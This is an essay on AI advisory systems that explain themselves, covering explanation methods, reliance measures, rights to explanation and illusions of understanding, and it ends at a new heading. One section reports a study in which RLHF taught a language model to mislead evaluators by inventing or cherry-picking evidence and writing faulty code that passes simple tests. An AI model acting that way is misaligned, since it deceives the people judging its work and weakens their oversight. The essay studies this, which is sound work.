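# AI advisers that explain themselves: understanding, dependence and the power to contest

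## What an explaining adviser shows, and what it means to rely on one

An advisory system is an AI system that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Lenders use such systems to judge credit applications, and hospitals use them to estimate how patients will fare. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two job offers to take is also using one. Some advisory systems give only a recommendation. Others add material meant to help the person understand and assess it, such as reasons, sources, a confidence figure or a record of past performance. Much of this material comes from a research field called explainable AI (XAI).

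Explanations are meant to help people use an AI adviser better by showing them why it recommends something. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Some hold that explanations build understanding. Others think they mainly make people agree with the advice, whether it is good or bad. A third group argues that people may rely on a well-tested adviser without understanding it, much as they take medicines that nobody fully understands. A fourth view is that understanding matters less than the power to challenge a recommendation successfully.

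### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's advisory system recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation and decides. The officer is the user, the person who receives the advice. The applicant is the person affected by the decision, and she may never see the officer's screen. Sometimes one person fills both roles, as when a patient asks a chatbot about her own symptoms. In lending they are nearly always two people, and an explanation that helps one may not help the other.

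The officer's screen could show any of the following (the figures are invented).

| Display | What it might look like here |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Refuse |
| Feature weights | Existing debt accounts for 40% of the result, income for 25% |
| Counterfactual | Approved if income were 15% higher |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier borrowers with comparable income and debt, three of whom defaulted |
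| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs that go through her debts and salary before the recommendation |
| Sources | Links to the bank's lending rules and to her account statements |
| Confidence figure | 70% |
| Overall performance | Right in 80 of 100 test cases |

Feature weights need the most explaining because their origin is not obvious. In a simple model, such as a logistic regression, a trained reader can take them from the formula. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) calls such models interpretable. A large neural network has no formula that can be read this way, so a second program has to estimate the weights from outside. One widely used program, SHAP, borrows a method from game theory, which *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates with a shared ride. If Alice orders the car, it costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs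 another 10. If Bob orders, it costs 15, and adding Alice costs 5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's contribution is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50, which together make up the 20-dollar fare. SHAP treats features such as income, debt and age as the passengers and the system's score as the fare, and the averages are the feature weights. The number of possible orders grows very quickly as features are added, so SHAP approximates the averages.

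LIME, another such program, fits a simple linear model around one applicant, so that the simple model refuses her too, and reports that model's coefficients. The next applicant would get different coefficients. As Babic and colleagues put it, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. LIME therefore produces a local explanation, good for one case at most. A global explanation describes the system across all cases, for example how heavily it weighs income.

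A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have flipped the result. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, which users see in full or in summary. A confidence figure is useful only so far as it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70 in 100 recommendations marked 70% should turn out correct. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants followed the system more often when its stated certainty was high.

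Studies often group these displays as "explanations", which is a mistake because people may react to them differently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a think-aloud study and a large experiment on language models that distinguished between them. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones.

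### Causal accounts and supporting arguments

An explanation can do two separate jobs. It can give a causal account of what in the system actually produced the recommendation. It can also give a supporting argument, meaning reasons to think the recommendation is right, whatever produced it.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use employment stability at all. The explanation is false as a causal account, but it may be a good supporting argument, because an unstable job is a sensible reason to doubt that someone will repay. Conversely, if the system refused the applicant because of her age, the true causal account would be a terrible argument for refusing her. An officer therefore needs a causal account to find out whether the system discriminates, and a supporting argument to judge whether this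 refusal is right. Faithfulness is how far a stated explanation matches what actually produced the recommendation, and a supporting argument can be sound without it.

Feature weights and counterfactuals look like causal accounts, but they vary in how well they succeed as such. A counterfactual that the bank obtains by rerunning the system with a higher income is at least true of the system, whereas LIME's weights are true of the stand-in. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI and causality, sets a stricter standard. It argues that explaining a single decision means identifying the causal factors that led from input to output, which requires a causal model. An analyst can use such a model to infer the background conditions behind the actual case, change an input, and compute the output that would have followed. The paper argues that an analyst who lacks one has only correlations. Sources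 and similar past cases serve mostly as supporting arguments. A reasoning trace reads like a causal account but may be only a supporting argument, and how faithful traces are is a contested empirical question.

The philosophical distinction between motivating and normative reasons nearly fits here. A motivating reason is whatever moved someone to act, good or bad, while a normative reason justifies the act. Babic and colleagues argue that programs like LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects to treating the outputs as reasons at all. Reason explanations presuppose a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and a black-box model is not one, so the outputs are better regarded as causal explanations. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is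 asking what kind of claim a feature weight is and the other whether that claim is true. Neither view justifies the officer in reading "debt: 40%" as the system's motive.

Courts already accept that what moved a decision-maker may differ from what justifies the decision. Babic and colleagues draw a comparison with American appeals judges, who ask whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what truly motivated the trial judge.

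The confidence figure and the performance record are grounds for believing the adviser, but they don't explain how it works or give reasons for or against the loan.

### Knowing that and understanding why

An officer who refuses the loan because the system recommends refusal, and who cannot judge the matter herself, is in the position of a layperson facing an expert. Hardwig (1985) gave the classic description of that position in *Epistemic Dependence*. In his formula, a layperson B has good grounds for thinking that an expert A's belief in some proposition p is well grounded. Epistemic dependence is holding a belief because a source holds it, without having the source's evidence or being able to judge it. B has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence, is not competent to do it, and perhaps never could be. B cannot assess the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand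 it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational.

Hardwig holds, oddly, that B's reasons show only that A is well placed to judge and are not evidence for p. He argues that the case for p gets no stronger when B discovers that A has evidence, and that a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with somebody who has looked into p itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts Hardwig's point about how much experts depend on each other but rejects the claim that the layperson has no evidence. Almassi's view seems more natural for a tested advisory system. If a system with a good record advises refusal, a sensible officer ought to change their estimate of whether the applicant will repay, and that is most of what people ordinarily mean by evidence. Hardwig concedes that the word "evidence" matters little, since most of his argument still holds if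 B's reasons depend logically on A's.

Hardwig's experts are people who have conducted an inquiry, which a credit model has not done in any ordinary sense. The officer's good reasons for trusting the model must therefore concern test results, so she depends on whoever ran the tests as well as on the model. Hardwig's formula can be extended to cover this, since he allows B (the officer) to rely on C (the tester), who vouches for A (the model).

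Dependence of this kind can give people knowledge without understanding. Hardwig imagines an authority on cancer research telling him, without showing him any studies, that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. He also imagines a physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle, when he has no idea what a quark is. If he does not know these things, then scientists do not know much of what they rely on either, because they depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig points to a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. He concludes that either people can know things second-hand, perhaps without fully understanding them, or the knower is the whole community. *On epistemic dependence* (Shevchenko, 2024) lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable consequences of accepting such dependence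 uncritically.

To understand something, in the sense that matters for advice, is to grasp the reasons for it well enough to apply them to new cases. One loan officer knows, on the system's authority, that the loan should not go ahead. Another knows why: the applicant's earnings vary from month to month, and in a bad month the repayments would leave her short of rent. If the applicant then asks for half the sum, the second officer can apply the same reasoning to the new request, while the first has to run the system again and accept its answer. This is deference, which means adopting a source's judgement in place of one's own.

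It also matters what a person understands. Someone can understand how the system arrives at its scores without understanding whether this loan is a good idea, and vice versa. Causal accounts help with the first, and supporting arguments help with the second.

### Measuring reliance in 100 cases

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, so a user can distrust a system and still follow its advice for lack of time. Users can also trust a system more or less than it deserves. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that smooth, human-like conversation with a chatbot makes it hard for users to match their trust to how trustworthy the chatbot is. Researchers who want to know whether people use advice well therefore measure what people do with it.

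Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a long-run habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Discernment is the rate at which a person follows right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice.

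Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 79 of 80 (98.75%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed (overreliance) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right final answers | 76 + 4 = 80 | 79 + 2 = 81 |
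| Discernment | 15 points | 8.75 points |

With explanations, accuracy rises by one point even though overreliance climbs from 80% to 90% and discernment falls from 15 to about 9 points. This happens because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one. The user follows three more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, for a net gain of one correct answer. A user who followed every recommendation would have a discernment of zero but still score 80, the same as the user without explanations.

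So accuracy alone cannot show whether people are judging the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point in a review of 22 experiments, 16 of which reported accuracy. The agreement rate, which here rises from 92% to 97%, cannot show it either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation. It distinguishes losses caused by following too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of advice-taking. When the AI is much better than the person, a general willingness to follow its advice improves results whether or not the person can spot its mistakes.

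Subtracting one rate from the other has a weakness near the top of the scale. Without explanations, the user rejects eight recommendations, four of them rightly. With explanations, the user rejects three, two of them rightly. Discrimination falls when measured in percentage points but improves when measured in odds (the odds ratio goes from 4.75 to about 8.8), and both descriptions are correct. For the bank, the change is that its officer now stops two bad recommendations instead of four.

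In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Performance improved, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

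Published overreliance figures are also not always comparable, because studies count overreliance differently. Many studies ask participants for an answer before showing the advice. If that answer is wrong and the system then agrees with it, one common scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe does not count the participant as overreliant, but the table above does.

Each of the 20 wrong recommendations affects a person. Explanations cut the officer's chance of catching the error from one in five to one in ten, and an applicant whom the officer wrongly refuses can then rely only on what she can do herself. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it reversed if the challenge is sound. It differs from recourse, the ability to get a better decision later by changing one's own circumstances. Both concern an individual decision, as *Counterfactual Explanations and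 the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, whereas the question of whether a bank should use the model at all concerns everyone it might score. Górski illustrates the difference between contestability and recourse with a counterfactual in which a 55-year-old learns that the system would have approved the loan for an applicant of 50 or younger. This explanation offers no recourse, since nobody can become younger, though cancelling a credit card might have led to a better result. But it does reveal that age counted against the applicant, who can use that in court.

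## The case that showing reasons builds understanding

People who want advisory systems to show their reasons usually hope for more than fewer errors. They think that a user who sees the reasons will be better able to judge the next case. The position can be set out as an argument with these premises:

1. A person can judge advice on its merits only if the reasons for it are available.
2. A person who judges those reasons, and accepts or rejects the advice because of them, remains responsible for the resulting belief.
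3. A person who judges reasons again and again learns the subject.

If these premises are true, users who see an adviser's reasons come to understand more and can answer for their decisions, while users who get recommendations without reasons can only obey or refuse them. The premises come from different authors, who do not all want the same kind of explanation.

### A doctor who disagrees with the model

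In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) defend the claims about judging and learning as they apply to medicine. They use "critical engagement" to mean that a practitioner looks at why a model made its recommendation, works out how those reasons bear on her own view, and then keeps or changes that view. They compare this to an argument between friends, in which one offers premises for a conclusion and the other checks whether the premises support it. Back-and-forth helps but isn't essential, since a reader can engage critically with a single letter of advice.

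In their main example, a doctor favours treatment X and the model recommends treatment Y. She finds that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With another patient, the same inspection might reveal that the model has made a rare mistake about ethnicity, and she would rightly stay with X.

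If the model gives no explanation, the doctor still knows that it recommends Y and is more accurate than she is. If she stays with X, she knowingly chooses the option with the worse expected outcome. If she switches, she abandons her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, regard this as a possible loss of integrity. She may also be tempted to invent a rationale for Y, and so deceive herself and the patient.

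Lim and colleagues admit that switching to Y would have helped the patient with or without an explanation. With the explanation, the doctor also knows about the disease. They also imagine a nurse who has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing trouble is in cardiac arrest but cannot say why. A model gives the same diagnosis, with the breathing pattern as the reason, and the nurse may then watch for that pattern in future patients.

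These invented cases favor the explanation. The doctor learns about the disease because she investigates further, and the weight on ethnicity only showed her where to look. The nurse has no time to reflect, and Lim and colleagues think that in emergencies the harm from delay may outweigh the value of critical engagement. Their real examples of learning come mostly from research. In one, a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients linked those outcomes to creatinine, a waste product measured in blood, and this led to a new score for deciding whom to treat with a form of heart-lung support. Lim and colleagues conclude only that hospitals have some reason to prefer transparent models, and that greater accuracy in other models could outweigh it.

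Others also defend the claim about responsibility. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, starts from the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs, and doubts that anyone can be responsible for a belief that came from influences beyond their control. When nobody can explain a system's output, people who act on it do not know why they are doing so, which makes it harder for them to accept responsibility and to act responsibly towards others. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, goes further and holds that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person has access to good grounds for it. On this view, users who settle for reliably correct answers from a language model have less justification for their beliefs and less incentive to understand.

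This is hard to reconcile with Hardwig's defence of relying on experts, but Hila allows some such reliance, because people who cannot assess a source's reasons can instead assess its reliability. A loan officer who has carefully examined a credit model's test results can answer for her decision to rely on it. So judging the reasons is probably the best way to stay responsible, but not the only one.

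A plausible justification is no evidence that a model's recommendation is right if it comes from a second program built to justify whatever the model recommends. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who defends all her decisions by hiring a rhetorician who could defend any conclusion. Even a sound justification would have no track record, because the tests that established the model's accuracy tested the process the model actually uses. Those tests don't validate every part of that process, though, since a model may be right 95% of the time as a whole while some of its hundreds of factors are noise.

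### What decision-makers owe the people affected

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues on behalf of the people affected. Its first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Officials arrest and execute him without telling him the charge. Its second is the Washington, D.C. school system, which fired teachers partly because of their scores from a complex, proprietary model that nobody could explain to them.

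These people lack informed self-advocacy, the set of abilities people use to present their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules (representation), planning ahead to meet them (agency) and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected (accountability). Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation because the interest in self-advocacy is weighty and widespread, opaque institutions threaten it, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives, with a tolerable burden. People hold this right against institutions they cannot reasonably avoid.

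Vredenburgh argues that to have a say in the rules or correct a mistake, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, rather than a list of feature weights. To plan ahead, they need the rule and general facts about cause and effect, such as what tends to make people able to repay a loan. They do not normally need the causal history of their own case. Her example is an Australian system that assumed welfare claimants earned their annual income evenly over the year, and so wrongly accused people with seasonal or precarious work of owing money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, claimants could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had produced their own notices.

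Without reasons, evidence is often not enough to show people that a decision is objectionable. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh thinks they would not see that a score was objectionable unless they knew the reason for using it.

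A rule simple enough for everyone to understand may be too crude to be accurate, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free help from experts, similar to welfare caseworkers. This makes the right to explanation more useful but weakens its link with understanding, because an applicant whose caseworker understands the rule has a capable advocate but may understand no more than before.

In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg object that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than others to achieve the same goods. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare to support a right. Vredenburgh herself concedes that an explanation of why an office denied someone benefits cannot overturn the denial without an appeals process.

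Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people more than disclosure. A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him about the coin. She owes him due consideration, which means deciding in a way that responds properly to his moral claims.

Decision-makers have duties about what they treat as evidence, which Grant and colleagues call duties of evidential consideration. A judge who has a risk score must not ignore a neurologist who testifies that a brain tumour, since removed, caused the defendant's past crimes. An employer must not treat race as evidence of how well someone will work, even if the statistics support it. Duties of practical consideration govern what decision-makers do with the facts. For example, an employer who has promised someone a post must give weight to the promise. A decision-maker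 who relies on a black box often cannot tell whether its rules respect these duties. A summary of how the system usually behaves is not enough, because it could miss a rule that almost never applies, such as one that rates everyone named Aloysius as highly dangerous.

Grant and colleagues also think that some decisions require a moral agent to deliberate, a requirement they call agential consideration. They imagine replacing each juror with a perfect computer model that returns the verdict the juror would have reached. This would still wrong the defendant, because no fellow citizen would have taken responsibility for the verdict. An advisory system leaves the final decision to a person, so it can meet the requirement, but only if that person thinks the case through.

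| Argument | Who needs the explanation | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Critical engagement (Lim and colleagues) | The practitioner | A faithful account, in plain language, of how the model reached its recommendation |
| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The person affected, or a free expert who helps them | The general rule, the main reasons for it and what people can do to meet it |
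| Duties of consideration (Grant and colleagues) | The decision-maker | The system's rules, including those for rare cases |

One display will rarely do all of this. The loan officer can check "Existing debt: 40%", but the applicant can't learn from it how much debt the bank would accept, and neither of them could detect an Aloysius rule from it. The same problem arises in medicine. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary patient, Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because he plays badminton. A doctor might guess that badminton stands for an active life and ask Hal what matters to him, but Hal would probably find the reason baffling. It also isn't clear which way an active life should count, since a fit patient may tolerate chemotherapy better but may also have more to lose from its side effects.

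### A proof and an X-ray

The strength of the argument for openness depends on the kind of reason an adviser can offer. Suppose a system states that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and supplies a proof. The first odd number is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So the formula holds for 1, therefore for 2, and so on. A reader who knows school algebra can check every line, and after that she no longer depends on the system for this belief. The explanation's faithfulness doesn't matter, because the proof is equally good however the system reached its answer. For a competent reader, the claims about judging advice and keeping responsibility are true in this case.

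The claim about learning is less secure, even for a proof. Someone can check each line and still not see why the first n odd numbers add up to a square. A picture of n by n tiles helps. Adding a row and a column takes n tiles along one side, n along the other and 1 in the corner, for a total of 2n + 1, the next odd number. A reader who sees this can work out the even numbers without help. Starting from a 1-by-2 rectangle, the same kind of border takes 4 tiles, then 6, then 8, so the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1). The line-by-line proof is also correct, but the tiles make it easier to extend the reasoning to a new case.

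Suppose a system reports a tumour on a chest X-ray and colours the region that most affected its output. The radiologist knows where to look but not what the system responded to. It could be the density of the tissue, the outline of a shadow or a mark that the scanner left. If she looks and recognises a tumour, she has a reason of her own, and the highlight was a useful pointer. If she sees nothing unusual, the highlight gives her no reason she can judge, even if it accurately shows which region affected the output. She is then in much the same position as the doctor with the unexplained treatment Y.

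Lim and colleagues cite a study in which AI models detected patients' race from X-rays and other medical images, even after researchers had accounted for obvious clues such as body build and tissue density. Trained professionals could not. Lim and colleagues treat this as a sign that studying AI models can lead to discoveries, and they may be right about researchers who have months to study a model. A radiologist with a patient waiting is less able to learn from one, because an image can contain information that she cannot see even when she knows where it is. Highlighting the region the system relied on also would not show her whether the system was using it as a stand-in for race, which Grant and colleagues would often count as inadmissible evidence.

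Credit scoring is more like the X-ray than the proof. A feature weight identifies debt as a factor, and the officer can usually explain why debt matters, but only from her own knowledge. This suggests that such explanations work best for people who already know the subject, which weakens the claim that they teach it.

### Human experts are opaque too

One objection is that people are no more transparent than machines. Grant and colleagues acknowledge psychological research that casts doubt on how well people know their own reasons, and even people who know their reasons may not report them truthfully. Doctors misread test results because they neglect how rare a disease is, and many people take race or sex into account without realising it. If we still accept human judgement, demanding more transparency from AI looks like a double standard.

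Ross (2022) reports in *AI and the expert* that philosophers disagree about whether a higher standard for AI is justified, and argues that they compare AI with the wrong people. Ordinary people making important decisions have to give reasons that others can follow. Specialists often can't give such reasons, but Ross, like Hardwig, thinks laypeople can reasonably take their advice anyway.

Grant and colleagues reply that their argument does count against human decision-makers to some extent, and that it should. But interpretable models offer an alternative to both human judgement and black boxes. Simple linear models often predict better than human experts, and recent work suggests that interpretable models often do about as well as black boxes. Grant and colleagues add that different standards may suit different decision-makers. For example, secrecy may protect human jurors from manipulation,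 but computer models of jurors would not need that protection.

This reply is convincing for lending, where American lenders typically use interpretable models already. It is weaker for X-rays, because a readable formula over individual pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. Grant and colleagues themselves count systems that read mammograms among the most impressive successes of black-box AI, so the choice there may be between two opaque advisers. In any case, the objection does little to weaken Lim and colleagues' claim that reasons are useful, which can be true even if it is acceptable to rely on a doctor or a model that cannot give any.

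### What has to be true

This case is partly moral or philosophical, but it also depends on facts. Unless users can check the reasons directly, as with a proof, the reasons shown have to match what produced the recommendation. Users have to judge those reasons well enough to reject bad advice, rather than take a fluent explanation as a sign that the advice is sound. Experiments on error detection test whether they do. After practice with explanations, people have to perform better without the adviser than people who saw only its recommendations. The applicant, or someone acting for her, has to be able to use what the bank discloses. And where openness means choosing a simpler model, any loss of accuracy has to be small enough to accept.

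## The case that explanations win agreement without understanding

Critics of AI advisers that explain themselves usually accept that people like explanations. They object that an explanation can make a user more confident and more willing to agree without making her better at judging the advice. This could happen in several ways, some with much better evidence than others.

### Mistaking clarity for understanding

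People are poor judges of how well they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence.

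Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found the same drop among 240 online participants who rated their understanding of six devices and explained one. But participants also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't tried to explain. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, they claimed to know less about how snow forms. Second ratings tend to be lower than first ones anyway, so two further experiments included a group that explained nothing, and the effect held up. The drop may therefore be partly a general loss of confidence, whereas the usual account attributes it to gaps people discover in their knowledge of the thing they explain.

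*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests a less dramatic reading of the illusion, in which people asked how something works may instead answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it.

These experiments measure what people think they already know, whereas the worry about AI advisers is about what people think they have learned from an explanation. The result plausibly extends to advisers. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that believing in a source's authority or mistaking a shallow explanation for a deep one could make the illusion worse. Both papers base these claims on related research, not on tests of AI advisers.

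Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, gives a reason the mistake would matter. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need some signal that they have thought enough about a question. They use a feeling of clarity as that signal and keep thinking while they are confused. The habit is sensible because clarity often accompanies understanding. But someone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

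Nguyen considers how someone might fake the feeling of understanding by looking at what real understanding lets people do: connect facts, sort new cases, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A body of ideas designed for its appeal can make all of these things feel easy. Its designer has an advantage over honest inquirers because the ideas only have to seem right until people stop examining them, whether or not they are true.

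Nguyen's two case studies are conspiracy theories and institutional metrics, and the second is closer to an AI adviser. At a university where he once worked, staff entered students' test scores into a database that linked each course to the department's goals, and those goals to the university's official values. He could see exactly how his course supported the values, and could easily produce evidence that he taught well. But nothing in the system prompted him to ask whether the scores captured a good education. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive him. Feature weights could have the same effect on a loan officer. She can copy "existing debt: 40%" into the file, repeat it to a colleague and compare it with last week's applicant without asking whether the figure describes the model correctly.

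Psychologists have tested a small part of this. People more readily accept statements that are easy to process, such as those that are familiar or printed in a legible font. Reber and Unkelbach, whom Nguyen cites, conclude that relying on this ease is a good strategy when most of the statements people encounter are true. By that standard, it is reasonable to trust clear explanations from an adviser that is right in 80 of 100 cases. But if the explanations of the 20 wrong recommendations are just as clear, clarity can't help anyone find the errors.

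Nguyen calls his main claim a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024) raises a related worry in *The dark side of clarity*, arguing that the experience of clarity can sometimes compel belief and do epistemic damage. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) raises the possibility that the harm grows over time, because people who come to trust a language model because of its facile explanations may ask it for fewer later.

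### Explanations with no content

If a feeling is enough to win people over, an explanation might persuade them even when it contains no information. Langer and colleagues (1978) tested this by having a researcher ask people who were about to use a library copier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies, which told them nothing new. When she had 20 pages, the uninformative reason no longer helped.

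Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with an AI adviser. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones (for example, that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and ten saw real ones, which described the calculation and the system's level of certainty.

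| Participants (of 10 in each group) | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The last row is the most striking: eight people felt they had understood a process nobody had described to them. But the groups are very small, and Eiband and colleagues give only descriptive results. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups were going to choose salad whatever they saw, all four would be assigned to the same group by chance about 9% of the time. All 30 participants also had a background in IT.

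The explanations weren't entirely empty either. One was that users would get the best result from the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. That gives no reason, but it is a promise, and the four who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise rather than to the word "since".

Other experiments found that bad explanations put people off. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser. Those given bogus explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful to the system, were less likely to follow the AI. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy in an image-classification task when its explanations made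 little sense to them.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations never raised users' reported trust, and they lowered it for the best classifier. Users did not trust the worst classifier, whatever explanation came with it. With the 76% classifier, users' behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random.

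So adding an explanation does not reliably win people over. The explanation probably has to seem sensible. One that repeats the obvious does, as Eiband's did, but a random one may not.

This is only partly reassuring, because an accurate system may rely on patterns that make no sense to people. A faithful explanation may then lead them to trust the system less than its accuracy warrants, which gives designers a reason to show a plausible explanation instead.

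Many positive findings also don't show whether users responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of a tool for Bayesian optimisation (a method for choosing which settings to try next), explanations as rules, as pictures and in ordinary language all raised total scores on a trust questionnaire. These were real explanations, and users may have had good reason to trust the tool more. To test whether the content mattered, researchers would need to give some users an empty explanation instead of none, as Eiband and colleagues recommend.

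### Reasons shaped to suit an audience

An explanation that has to satisfy an audience may change to suit it. Nguyen argues this in *Transparency is Surveillance* about human experts who answer to the public. Transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who can't assess many of the experts' real reasons. Some of these reasons take training to assess, and others rest on trained perception, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. Experts therefore feel pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can follow, which distorts what they say and sometimes what they do.

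The distortion comes in degrees. In the mildest case, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already described, experts do what they would have done anyway and invent a reason for the record. A doctor acts on instinct, then fills in the form with something that fits the official criteria. If overseers can check the stated reasons, experts may have to restrict themselves to actions they can defend in public. Nguyen's example is the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding agency that Congress criticised for supporting plays with poor ticket sales. Such an agency might choose the best plays from among those that will sell reasonably well. In the most severe case, it would start picking plays for their sales. Nguyen thinks this happens, and cites research on American law schools, where administrators first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values and within a decade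 had mostly made the rankings their main goal.

Advisory systems can go wrong in similar ways, though they lack a human expert's motives. A justification that a program writes after the system has made its recommendation resembles the doctor's form. A hospital that rejects an accurate model because nobody can explain it accepts the kind of restriction Nguyen describes. Developers who train a language model on human approval optimize it for its audience's reaction.

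The last of these has direct experimental support. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs according to how highly people rate them, or how highly a second model predicts people would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a model on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After the training, people judged more of the model's answers correct, but it was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model more often invented evidence or chose it selectively. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more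 often passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

Nobody had asked for misleading answers, but when evaluators can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a correct one, the training rewards both equally. The evaluators worked under a time limit and would presumably have caught more errors with an hour for each answer, but the typical user of an adviser doesn't have an hour either.

Nguyen still sees a need for transparency because it exposes bias and corruption, and he thinks scrutiny is most justified where those are likely. A lender with a history of discrimination is a good candidate. He also thinks that disclosure to other experts distorts less than disclosure to the public, because experts can assess the real reasons. In lending, that would favour giving auditors a model's full details over relying on the explanation shown to a loan officer or applicant.

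### Reasoning traces as a display of thought

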